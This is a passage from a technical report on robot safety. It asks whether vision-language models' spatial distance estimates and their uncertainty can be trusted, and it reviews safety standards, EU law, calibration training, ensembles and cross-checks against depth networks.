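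The specification also sets a minimum coverage probability for each class of sensor. *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), a presentation by the sensor maker SICK, gives an example for class B, which corresponds to performance level b. The sensor has a measurement uncertainty of 40 mm and a coverage probability above 99.999%, and the machine needs its protection once an hour. The sensor may then miss at most one demand in 100,000, which matches the limit for level b. Class D, which corresponds to level d, is two classes higher.

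The corrected intervals from Seoul were about 25 times as wide as this uncertainty, and they missed the true distance 10,000 times as often. If the errors followed a normal distribution, raising the coverage from 90% to 99.999% would widen the 1.0 m to about 2.7 m. The arm's protective distance would then be about 3.6 m, and the clear area around it about 40 m². Real errors often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so these figures are probably too low.

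IEC (2026) has drafted a full international standard to replace the specification. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft, and its text may still change.

Certified sensors also have narrow limits of use. The operating instructions for SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2024), a safety-rated depth camera, restrict it to indoor industrial sites where everyone is an adult who has received instructions. The camera does not detect transparent objects. A home with children and glass doors is outside those limits, so certification for factory use does not establish how certain a distance must be before a household robot may act on it.

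### AI inside a safety function

Guidance on AI in safety functions is still at an early stage. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes the relevant properties, risks and methods for three uses of AI. An AI system can perform part of a safety function, for example by judging whether a person is too close. It can also control the equipment while a conventional safety function guards against its mistakes. Finally, engineers can use AI to design safety functions.

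When a vision-language model plans routes and a laser scanner stops the robot, the scanner is the conventional guard and has to meet the performance level. The model's distance estimates then affect how well the robot works. If the robot has no such scanner and stops only when the model estimates that a person is near, the model performs the safety function and has to meet the performance level itself.

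ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. The comment period on the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements appear, a robot builder has no agreed procedure for showing that a learned model meets level d.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its list of the most strictly controlled products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers must involve an independent body in certifying these products. The wording may not cover a model whose weights stay fixed after training, since it no longer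 evolves in use.

The regulation sets general health and safety requirements but no numerical requirement for distance accuracy or coverage. Manufacturers usually show compliance through technical standards such as those above.

A second law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026. It changed how the European Union regulates AI in machinery but left the starting date unchanged. Previously, a vision system that detects people near a machine could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028.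 In the meantime, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lets manufacturers rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act to show that high-risk systems comply.

The same law narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system performs one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that serve only convenience, automation or better performance do not count, even if they are part of a regulated machine. A model that estimates the width of a gap so that a robot can choose a shorter route would probably fall outside the definition, as long as something else prevents collisions. Because the classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, a builder could describe a model as a convenience when the robot in practice depends on it to avoid people, although the machine as a whole would still have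 to be safe.

### Protecting people and finishing the task

ISO 10218 probably does not cover the robot in the running example, because ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. But the robot's collisions follow the same physics as a factory robot's, and the people near it include children and visitors who have had no instructions. A lower standard of protection at home would be hard to justify, although a light, slow robot can do less harm and may need a lower performance level.

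IEC TS 62998-1 distinguishes a safety-related zone, in which a sensor must detect people, from an automation-related zone, in which it detects objects so that the machine can do its task. One sensor can have both zones, with different requirements for each.

For the job itself, the required certainty depends on the consequences of a miss. Suppose a robot picks up cups using 90% intervals, and whenever the true distance falls outside the interval, the grasp fails and the robot loses 20 seconds. Failures then add an average of about 2 seconds per cup, so measuring each cup more carefully would be worthwhile only if it took less time than that. If the cups are valuable or full of hot coffee, it might be reasonable to require 99% or more.

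Damage to objects can also endanger people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* gives the examples of a litter-collecting robot that takes away someone's medical supplies or knocks over a charcoal grill and scatters the embers. Whether the robot at the gap may act on a 90% interval therefore depends on what stands beside it. An empty chair can take a slow bump, but the robot has to treat a chair with a child on it as a person.

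## Can training make a model's spatial uncertainty trustworthy?

Training can bring a model's uncertainty close to its real errors on questions and rooms like those it learned from. The evidence is much thinner for unfamiliar places, and almost none of it concerns distances in metres. Some researchers train the confidence that a model states with its answer. Others train a network to output a probability distribution over the positions of objects, which suits a robot's planner better because the planner can use it to calculate the chance of a collision.

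### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this costs a model nothing for guessing and often worsens calibration. They have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1, and use the reward

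R = a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when c = p, and it then equals p². The most rewarding confidence is therefore the true one, and because p² grows with p, the model also gains by picking its likeliest answer. For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average and a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.27.

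Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, adapted this to vision-language models. Their model states one confidence for what it saw, v, and another for its reasoning, r. The overall confidence C is 2vr / (v + r), which stays close to the lower of the two. With v = 0.3 and r = 0.9, C is 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. Leaving out a refinement that weights individual tokens, the reward is

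R = λ₁·a − λ₂·(C − a)² − λ₃·(v − S)²

where the λs are weights. S stands in for a label, because nobody has marked whether each of the model's image descriptions is right. Software calculates S from the model's own behaviour. It is high when hiding 80% of the image changes the model's output a lot, and when the model concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on 13 sets, mostly mathematics and geometry, with some logic and general questions about pictures.

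| Model | Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Original | 51.6% | 42.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Best competing method | 70.4% | 16.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 9.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 61.0% | 40.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Best competing method | 73.1% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 7.1 points |

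Some of this improvement comes from better answers, because when an overconfident model is right more often, the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrinks even if its stated confidence stays the same. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, the error was still 33.5 points for the smaller model and 22.0 for the larger one.

None of these tests involved estimating a distance, which would first require someone to set a tolerance. S also involves no comparison with measurements, so a self-consistent error about a chair's height can get a high S if the output depends on the image and the token probabilities are concentrated.

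*From Critic to Confidence* (2026) needs no tolerance because its reward falls smoothly as the absolute error grows. A second part of the network, the critic, learns to predict this reward, and its prediction serves as the confidence. This suits distances better, but the critic gives a single score, which a planner would still have to convert into a range of distances.

Reinforcement learning can make another uncertainty signal, the spread of a model's sampled estimates, less reliable. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output. The spread would then shrink whether or not the estimates had improved.

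### Does the confidence depend on what the model wrote?

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence responds to the text before it. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's image description, reasoning or answer with a different version and measured how much the distribution of confidence scores changed. The table gives the share of cases in which it barely changed, for the 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics questions.

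| Replaced text | Original model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82% to 90% |
| Reasoning | 18% to 23% | 34% to 48% |
| Answer | 58% to 72% | 78% to 89% |

After training, confidence depended even less on the text. The change was smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, where the figure for image descriptions rose from 64–73% to 70–79%.

The researchers also hid the model's own text from it before it stated a confidence. Hiding up to three quarters of the text lowered the confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised the confidence again. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the trained model's responses, and its confidence did not consistently fall after them.

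Yet the trained confidence is still informative. In the same study, VL-Calibration raised the smaller model's chance of giving a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one from 54% to 76%, where random confidence scores would give 50%. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one set of questions, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while the original model's fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

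These results are consistent if the model's confidence comes mostly from the question and image directly, as a judgment of how hard such questions usually are. That judgment helps sort easy questions from hard ones, but it is less useful for a robot facing an unusual chair in an ordinary-looking room, because a mistake in the model's description of the chair would probably leave its confidence unchanged. The judgment may also be wrong in a new building, where different questions are hard. The critique covers mainly mathematics questions and one family of models, so neither side has been tested on distance estimates in metres.

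### Certainty about the position of a box

*SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using the uncertainty in the numbers it writes. As it reasons, the model draws boxes around the relevant objects by writing four pixel coordinates for each. Its uncertainty at each digit is measured by how widely it spreads probability over the possible tokens. A box earns more reward if it overlaps well with a reference box from a separate detection network, and this reward counts for more if the model was more certain of the digits.

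Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking tended to be more certain about worse boxes, with a correlation of +0.38 between uncertainty and overlap. After training, the correlation was −0.42, and the most certain quarter of boxes overlapped their references by 77% on average, compared with 36% for the least certain quarter.

Unlike the Brier score, this reward does not directly penalize confident mistakes, because more certainty never lowers the reward for any given box. Average uncertainty fell from 92% to 74% of its maximum, while accuracy on the spatial test questions rose only from 44% to 48%.

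A box also gives only an object's size in the image, but estimating distance requires its real size too. This may be why SpatialCORE only slightly improved accuracy on size and scale in SPATIALAB, from the original model's 40.5% to 41.7%.

### Training on the likelihood

A network can output a distribution directly, for example a mean m and a standard deviation s for the width of a gap. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the measured value y. For a normal distribution this is

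−log p(y) = log s + (y − m)² / (2s²) + constant

The first term rewards a small s, and the second penalises an error that is large compared with s. Suppose the network estimates that the 0.67 m gap is 0.80 m wide.

| Standard deviation s | Loss, without the constant |
|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 17.2 |
| 0.05 m | 0.4 |
| 0.13 m | −1.5 |
| 1.00 m | 0.0 |

The loss is lowest when s equals the actual error, 0.13 m. Over many similar cases, the best s is the typical size of the error. The loss penalizes overconfidence far more than excessive caution, and the penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score for one answer cannot exceed 1.

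Ordinary language-model training also uses a negative log-likelihood, but it scores only the probability of the correct next token, so it doesn't reward a wrong distance for being close to the true one. Vision-language models with a depth output are often trained only to reduce prediction error. *DepthEvidence* (2026), for instance, combines loss terms for depth error, fine structure and object boundaries, none of which trains the network to estimate its own likely error.

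### The Language Sensor Model

*Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of likelihood training for positions in metres. A person tells a robot "I left my backpack on the table", and the robot must work out where the backpack probably is from that sentence and a map of the furniture made on an earlier visit. The map does not show the backpack, and the robot is not given a photograph.

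Their Language Sensor Model works in two steps. A large language model first lists the objects that the sentence could refer to, such as two different tables, and gives each a weight. A smaller trained network then predicts a three-dimensional normal distribution around each one. The result is a Gaussian mixture:

p(x) = Σ wᵢ · N(x; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

The weights wᵢ represent which table the person meant, while the mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ represent where on or near that table the backpack lies. The network trains on the negative log-likelihood of the true position, plus a term for the plain distance between μ and that position, so that it cannot make up for poor estimates just by widening its distributions.

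To check calibration, Naveen and colleagues use the average normalised estimation error squared (ANEES), the average of

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

where y is the true position. In one dimension, this is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, and it averages 1 if the variance is right. Three dimensions give 3. Higher values mean overconfidence and lower values mean excessive caution. If all the standard deviations are half as large as they should be, ANEES is 12.

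They compared their model with GPT-5.2, which generated its own means and covariances, a vision-language model given a top-down view of the map, and 3D-ViSTA, an existing network that they retrained to output distributions. They also rescaled GPT-5.2's covariances with factors fitted on separate examples. Every method received the correct reference object. They measured error as root mean square error (RMSE).

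| Method | RMSE, familiar scenes | ANEES, familiar scenes | RMSE, new scenes | ANEES, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.78 m | 72.0 | 3.68 m | 171.9 |
| GPT-5.2, one scaling factor | 1.78 m | 4.2 | 3.68 m | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, one factor per axis | 1.78 m | 4.2 | 3.68 m | 8.2 |
| Vision-language model | 2.27 m | 50.1 | 2.79 m | 79.6 |
| 3D-ViSTA, retrained | 1.55 m | 4.7 | 3.66 m | 9.1 |
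| Language Sensor Model | 0.71 m | 1.8 | 1.46 m | 3.4 |

An ANEES of 72 corresponds to standard deviations about five times too small. Rescaling nearly fixed this in familiar scenes, but a single factor applies the same correction to easy and hard cases, and it doesn't change the estimates themselves. These averages are unstable because a few extreme misses dominate them. The Language Sensor Model's ANEES of 3.4 has a standard deviation of 16.7, so an average near 3 can still include some very overconfident cases.

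### What overconfidence does to a robot's map

Naveen and colleagues then combined each language estimate with what a robot's camera saw. Their system, VL-Map, divides the space into small cubes and, for each cube, adds the log probability from the camera to the log probability from the sentence. Adding logarithms gives a confident mistake great influence. In one dimension, if the backpack is 0.4 m from the predicted centre, a standard deviation of 0.1 m gives its true position about 450 times less probability density than a standard deviation of 0.4 m.

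All methods used the same recorded camera sequences. The table gives the information gain, which compares the probability a method assigns to the true position with the probability that position would get from an even spread over the whole space. Zero means the method did no better than the even spread, and +3.77 means it assigned the true position about 43 times as much probability as the even spread would.

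| Language estimate | Gain, target came into view (44 runs) | Runs ending with almost no probability on the target | Gain, target never in view (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, camera only | −0.60 | 79.5% | −5.20 |
| GPT-5.2, whole mixture at once | −6.22 | 52.3% | −1.15 |
| GPT-5.2, one object at a time | −1.85 | 38.6% | −2.93 |
| Vision-language model | −2.26 | 50.0% | −4.89 |
| Language Sensor Model | +3.77 | 4.5% | +1.65 |

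The third column covers the 44 runs in which the target came into view. In those runs, every overconfident language estimate produced a lower gain than the camera alone, and only the Language Sensor Model improved the map. Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have done better to ignore the other estimates. That holds for the gain in these runs, but fewer runs ended with almost no probability on the target when the robot used those estimates than when it used the camera alone. The estimates also beat the camera alone when the target never came into view.

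The comparison does not isolate calibration either, because the Language Sensor Model's estimates were also much more accurate. The fusion results omit the rescaled versions of GPT-5.2, which would have helped separate the two effects. Three runs on a real four-legged robot gave an average gain of 4.34.

### Learning from views the robot will not have

*RevealBelief* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) trains a model on the uncertainty that comes from hidden parts of a scene. A teacher network receives the same pictures as a student network, plus four taken from other positions. The student learns to match the teacher's probability distribution over complete scenes, each represented as a list of objects with positions and sizes.

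Suppose a desk hides the seat of a chair, and in 60% of similar rooms the seat has a box on it. The teacher has extra views and can often see the seat, so it assigns the box a high probability in some rooms and a low one in others. The student cannot tell these rooms apart, so the prediction that best matches the teacher on average is 60%. Training on the true scenes would in theory lead to the same answer, but the teacher's probabilities make training less noisy, and students did better the more extra views their teacher had.

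The software answers a yes-or-no question by drawing 1,024 scenes from the student's distribution and calculating the share in which the answer is yes. The main test used 19,968 of these questions about real rooms from ScanNet.

| Method | Brier score | Brier score after one more view |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model trained on the answers | 0.1901 | 0.1531 |
| Same student, trained on the true scenes | 0.1689 | 0.1262 |
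| RevealBelief | 0.1574 | 0.1087 |

RevealBelief scored 6.8% better than the same student trained on true scenes, and 13.9% better once both had one more picture, which takes a robot time to get. After a final adjustment on separate scans, the expected calibration error was below one point for both and about two points for the vision-language model. Calibration was already good, so most of the gain came from telling yes from no more accurately.

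The questions concern direction, depth order, relative distance, support and counts. A typical one asks whether one object is more than 15 cm further away than another, so an answer can depend on a metric threshold but is never a distance. The sampled scenes contain object positions in steps of 5 cm, so a planner could in principle count how many scenes leave a gap wider than 0.70 m, but Wang and colleagues did not check such widths against measurements.

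### New rooms, new cameras and rare errors

Both systems hold up moderately well in indoor scenes they did not train on. The Language Sensor Model's error doubled in new scenes, but its predicted uncertainty also grew, so the model was only slightly overconfident. Its lead over the retrained 3D-ViSTA was smaller on the likelihood itself, 4.17 against 4.59, where lower is better. Even a well-calibrated uncertainty of well over a metre is little help at a 0.80 m gap. RevealBelief scored 0.1621 on ScanNet++, a different collection of indoor scans, without further training or adjustment, compared with 0.1752 for the student trained on true scenes.

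The evidence on cameras is mostly about the distance estimates rather than their uncertainty. Yu and colleagues convert all images to one focal length, and *DepthEvidence* feeds the camera data to the network, so that scale carries over between lenses. When Wang and colleagues replaced the recorded camera positions with ones estimated from the images, RevealBelief's Brier score barely changed, from 0.1574 to 0.1592. The Language Sensor Model depends instead on its map. Errors of 0.1 m in the positions of mapped objects hardly affected its likelihood score, but errors of 0.5 m raised it from 0.94 to 1.65. A map built from a vision-language model's distances could easily contain errors that large.

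Rare errors are harder still. The industrial limit in the earlier example allowed a dangerous miss in about 3 of every 10 million critical decisions, but with 1,024 sampled scenes, the smallest nonzero risk RevealBelief can output is about 1 in 1,000. Sampling those scenes took 43.6 seconds on eight data-centre graphics cards.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit that training cannot remove. Suppose that among chairs that look the same in photographs, 10% are low-backed in the training homes and 50% are low-backed in a new home. The model must give the same probability of a low back in both places, so it is wrong by at least 20 percentage points in at least one of them. Only new information, such as measurements taken in the new home, can reveal which home the robot is in.

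## Do ensembles and independent checks reveal the errors?

An ensemble is a group of models, or variants of one model, whose disagreement a planner can use as a measure of uncertainty. It reveals errors only where its members differ. If every member treats the low-backed chair in the running example as an ordinary chair, they will all estimate the 0.67 m gap at about 0.80 m. A check that works in a different way, such as an object detector, is more likely to catch a shared error. However, researchers have mostly tested such checks on directions and on which object a phrase refers to, and hardly at all on distances in metres.

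### What the members vary

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards, so each run gives a slightly different estimate.

| Method | What varies | Cost of n estimates |
|---|---|---|
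| Deep ensemble | The weights | n training runs, n networks in memory, n runs per image |
| Sub-ensemble | Only the output modules; all members share one image encoder | One encoder run and n runs of a small module |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off | One network in memory, n runs |
| Different models | Architecture, training data and developer | n models in memory, or n calls to outside services |
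| Several prompts or views | The question or the picture | One model, n runs; new views also take driving time |

*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) reports time, memory and energy measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. One run of the depth network took 27 ms and used 138 MB of memory. A deep ensemble of ten added 252 ms and 1,245 MB. With that ensemble, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 14 cm between estimates. Ten runs with Monte Carlo dropout used as much energy as the ensemble but almost no extra memory. Vision-language models are far larger, and five models with 8 billion parameters each would fill about 80 GB at two bytes per parameter.

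Deep ensembles are also a poor fit for large pretrained networks. *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2026) left them out of its comparison because starting each network from random weights would discard the pretraining that makes it accurate. A builder could fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model instead, but the copies would probably keep many of the same errors.

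### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose that each member's error has a standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two members have a correlation r. Each error then behaves like the sum of two parts: one that all members share, with variance r·s², and one of the member's own, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging n members shrinks only their own parts:

variance of the mean = s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

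The shared part moves all the estimates together, so the members differ from one another by about s·√(1 − r).

Suppose n = 5 ensemble members each have errors with a standard deviation of s = 0.5 m, and the correlation between any two members' errors is r = 0.8. The standard deviation across their estimates is then about 0.22 m. The variance of their mean is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.04) = 0.21 m², so the mean is typically off by 0.46 m, about twice the spread. If errors are normally distributed and a planner used 0.22 m as the standard deviation, its 90% intervals would contain the true distance about 58% of the time. If it also divided by √5, as one would for independent measurements, they would contain it about 28% of the time.

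| Correlation r | Typical difference between members | Typical error of the average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 m | 0.22 m |
| 0.5 | 0.35 m | 0.39 m |
| 0.8 | 0.22 m | 0.46 m |
| 0.95 | 0.11 m | 0.49 m |

As the members' errors become more correlated, the members agree more closely, but their average becomes less accurate. Adding members hardly helps. With r = 0.8, even fifty would only reduce the error from 0.46 m to 0.45 m.

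The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many scenes. A bias shared by all members increases the error of their average but leaves their disagreement unchanged. If all five members also overestimate by 0.40 m, GPT-5.2's median overestimate on the sidewalks in Seoul, the typical error rises to 0.61 m, but the members still differ by only 0.22 m. Nobody seems to have measured r for the distance estimates of vision-language models.

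### Five methods on one depth network

The best evidence on estimates in metres comes from dedicated depth networks. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich added five methods of estimating uncertainty to Depth Anything V2 and fine-tuned it separately on photographs of rooms, street scenes, aerial images and household objects. Three of the methods compare several estimates: a sub-ensemble with ten output modules, Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs, and a comparison of the original image with two flipped copies. The other two need only one run. In one, the network predicts a variance along with each depth and trains on the likelihood, as the Language Sensor Model does, and in the other it learns a general confidence score.

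The table gives results for the largest version of the network. A pixel counts as wrong if its estimated depth is off by more than a factor of 1.25, and as flagged if its uncertainty is above the median for its image. Random uncertainties would flag about half of the wrong pixels.

| Method | Time per image | Wrong pixels flagged: rooms | Streets | Household objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 57 ms | 91% | 62% | 61% |
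| Monte Carlo dropout | 570 ms | 80% | 58% | 58% |
| Sub-ensemble | 132 ms | 73% | 57% | 57% |
| Flipped images | 173 ms | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Learned confidence | 57 ms | 27% | 49% | 43% |

A single network that predicted its own variance flagged the most errors in all three settings and ran as fast as the network without uncertainty estimates. On streets, however, uncertainty tracked error more closely with the sub-ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which had rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.71, against 0.53 for the predicted variance. On the aerial images, the predicted variance flagged only 29% of the wrong pixels, which is worse than chance. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the very long distances, which inflate the likelihood loss.

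The household objects are probably the most relevant case for a robot arm. The network was trained on about 49,000 computer-generated images and tested on 457 real photographs, where even the best method flagged only 61% of the wrong pixels. The study measured whether the uncertainty was larger where the error was larger, not whether it was the right size in metres. A planner could therefore use the uncertainty to decide which parts of a picture to distrust, but not yet to set a safety margin.

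### Disagreement between views

A moving robot sees the same chair from many positions, and a depth network's estimates are often inconsistent from one image to the next. Sudhakar and colleagues used this inconsistency to estimate uncertainty. Their software groups the pixels of each depth map into three-dimensional blobs. It uses the camera's movement to work out which blobs from earlier images should coincide with the new ones, then measures disagreement as the distance between matching blobs. The method can also use an ensemble with little extra computation by running a different member on each new image.

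The networks were trained on one collection of rooms and tested on 100 video sequences from another, ScanNet. Calibration error here refers to the predicted probability that a depth is within 25% of the truth.

| Method | Calibration error | Energy per image for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of ten | 17 points | 1,857 mJ |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten runs | 24 points | 1,854 mJ |
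| One network with predicted variance | 24 points | 10 mJ |
| The same, plus disagreement between views | 13 points | 61 mJ |
| Ensemble, one member per image, plus disagreement between views | 12 points | 66 mJ |

The networks were about equally accurate, estimating depth to within 25% of the true value for 68% to 70% of pixels. Ten runs with dropout were no better calibrated than one run with a predicted variance. Comparing views beat the full ensemble while using about 3% of its energy. However, comparing views requires overlapping pictures, a static scene, and a good estimate of the camera's movement.

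The uncertainty estimates failed where the networks were furthest from their training data. On roads and in forests, networks trained only on rooms were almost never within 25% of the true depth, yet the uncertainty from both the ensemble and the comparison of views stayed far too small. Sudhakar and colleagues explain that disagreement cannot exceed the range of the estimates. A bias that all the estimates share produces no disagreement, so if they lie within a metre of one another and the true depth is tens of metres away, the uncertainty is still only about a metre.

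Disagreement also becomes a weaker signal of error as models predict further ahead. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested ensembles of world models, networks that predict what will happen after a robot's next actions. In situations like those in training, the rank correlation between disagreement and physical error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to about 0.20 at 11 to 15 steps ahead.

Comparing views is much less promising for vision-language models, because several models in the ViewDiag tests repeated the same few numbers, so their estimates would differ little between views. Bhat and Yamasaki warn that stable but wrong answers may be more dangerous than uncertain ones.

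### Ensembles of vision-language models

No published study seems to have tested an ensemble of vision-language models on metric questions. The closest work uses school science and university-level questions about images. Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, combined models in groups of three. Each model gives one main answer and ten more with random sampling, so every question takes 33 answers. A language model then sorts the sampled answers by meaning, and the software calculates the entropy of the pooled answers, a measure of how widely they spread over different meanings. This total splits exactly into two parts:

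total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between the models

The split distinguishes three hesitant models from three that are each sure of a different answer. In groups of small open models, total uncertainty was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 76% of the time (chance is 50%). In groups of commercial models, disagreement between the models alone did best, at 82%. Pooled answers were also right 6 to 13 percentage points more often than the average single model's answers.

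Sorting by meaning does not suit distances, since 0.78 m and 0.80 m are different answers that mean nearly the same. The variance of the pooled estimates can still be split in the same way, into the average variance within each model plus the variance between the models' averages. A robot builder could calculate both parts from the same answers, but neither would reveal an error that every model makes. The CUSP paper warns that low disagreement does not imply a correct answer.

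The Seoul measurements suggest that shared errors are a problem for width estimates. All four models that Lieu and colleagues tested overestimated the sidewalk widths, so an average of the four would very probably have been too wide. A planner would have detected that the models differed by several tenths of a metre, but its interval would still have been centred on a width that was too large.

### A detector that checks the claim

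*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* checks claims such as "the dog is left of the person" with an object detector, a network that finds named objects in a picture and draws a box around each. If the centres of the two boxes are further apart horizontally than vertically, the software classes the relation as left or right, and otherwise as above or below. A small statistical model then estimates the probability that the claim is correct from four inputs: whether the boxes support the claim, how little they overlap, the detector's confidence score, and the vision-language model's token probability.

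The researchers built the statistical model from 705 labelled examples and tested it on 312 others. It scored a correct claim above a wrong one 67% of the time for BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, and 58% of the time for CLIP, which matches images to captions. A competing method, which asked BLIP-2 the question in five wordings and asked for its confidence, did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Leaving out BLIP-2's token probability hardly changed the result (66.8% instead of 67.4%), so nearly all the useful information came from outside BLIP-2. The check added 87 ms to BLIP-2's 190 ms.

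A score of 67% is modest. A robot could accept only 12% of claims if about 84% of those it accepted were to be right. The boxes alone were no better than chance at predicting errors, so the method also depends on labelled examples from similar pictures. The method struggles when the detector misses an object, when several similar objects are in view, and when objects are small or partly hidden. It covers only left, right, above, below and near.

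Boxes contain no metres, but they could support a cruder check on a distance. The relation Z = f · H / h from the first section can be turned round to give the height that a stated distance implies:

H = Z · h / f

If the chair's box is 300 pixels tall and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, an answer of 3.0 m implies a chair 0.90 m tall, which is plausible. An answer of 5.0 m implies a chair 1.50 m tall, so the software could reject it. But if ordinary chairs are between 0.75 and 1.05 m tall, the check accepts anything from 2.5 to 3.5 m. It would catch gross errors but miss the error at the gap. No one appears to have tested this check on vision-language models.

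### A record of past mistakes

Another way to judge a model without access to its internals is to look up how it did on similar questions. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for visual grounding, the task of finding the object that a phrase refers to. A grounding error could lead a robot to fetch hairspray instead of disinfectant.

The method needs a set of labelled examples and the model's answers to them, but no access to the model's weights or probabilities. For a new question, the software looks for examples that are similar in wording, in how well the words match the picture, and in the picture itself. Less similar examples get less weight, and one at a distance of 0.1 on all three measures counts for about 5% as much as an identical one. The software then uses the model's weighted record on these examples to estimate the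 probability that the new answer is right. If the record is mixed, the model often fails on such questions. The robot should also be careful when there are few similar examples, because there is then little evidence either way.

The table gives results on one part of RefCOCO, a public dataset of phrases and pictures. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if the uncertainty perfectly separates the right objects from the wrong ones.

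| Source of the uncertainty | Molmo | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| Record of past answers | 80.9 | 86.0 |
| Agreement between five runs on altered inputs | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| Both | 88.3 | 92.3 |

The record did slightly worse than five runs, but it needs no extra calls to the model. Combining the two beat either alone, so the record must contain information that repeated runs lack. This is consistent with the record catching mistakes that the model makes every time. A record from a different kind of picture brought little or no gain but did no harm.

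Zhang and colleagues also ran 70 trials in which a real robot picked objects from scattered or piled scenes and could ask a person questions. Robots that used the uncertainty did significantly better than one that GPT-5.1 controlled directly. Giving GPT-5.1 the same object detections without the uncertainty did not help, so its main problem was committing to an object too early.

None of these tests involved distances. For a robot that estimates gaps, the record would have to store measured errors in metres instead of right-or-wrong labels, which is close to how conformal prediction works.

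### Comparing the answer with a depth network

The most obvious way to check a distance in metres is to get a second estimate from a dedicated depth network. Such a network learns from measured depths rather than text, so its errors are probably less correlated with a vision-language model's than a second vision-language model's would be. It also adds little delay, since the largest version of Depth Anything V2 takes 57 ms per image, while a call to a large commercial model can take seconds.

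How much a second estimate helps depends on the correlation. Suppose that the gap is exactly as wide as the robot and that neither method is biased, so each overestimates the width half of the time. If the robot enters only when both methods put the gap above 0.70 m, and errors follow a normal distribution, it enters with probability

1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

This is 25% if the errors are independent and about 40% if r = 0.8. A second check therefore removes half of the wrong entries if its errors are independent, but only a fifth if they are this strongly correlated.

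Different depth networks seem to fail on different images, since there was hardly any image on which every network that Jiang and colleagues tested failed. But a depth network's estimate isn't reliable enough to correct a vision-language model's. In ViewDiag, ZoeDepth was no better indoors than the best vision-language models. When the two methods disagree, at least one is wrong, but the robot can't tell which. The safe response is to use the smaller of the two estimated widths or to take a measurement.

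The comparison should happen in ordinary software rather than in the prompt. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* found that adding an estimated depth map to the prompt also raised the share of misled answers. The software needs to identify which pixels belong to the chair and which to the wall, because a point just past the chair's edge gives the distance to whatever is behind it.

No published test seems to show how well disagreement between a vision-language model and a depth network predicts the vision-language model's error in metres. Even if it predicted the error well, the scale problem would remain, because both methods infer size from appearance. If both misjudge the chair's height in the same way, only a known length or a sensor reading could reveal the error.

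## How does conformal prediction turn an estimate into an interval with a guarantee?

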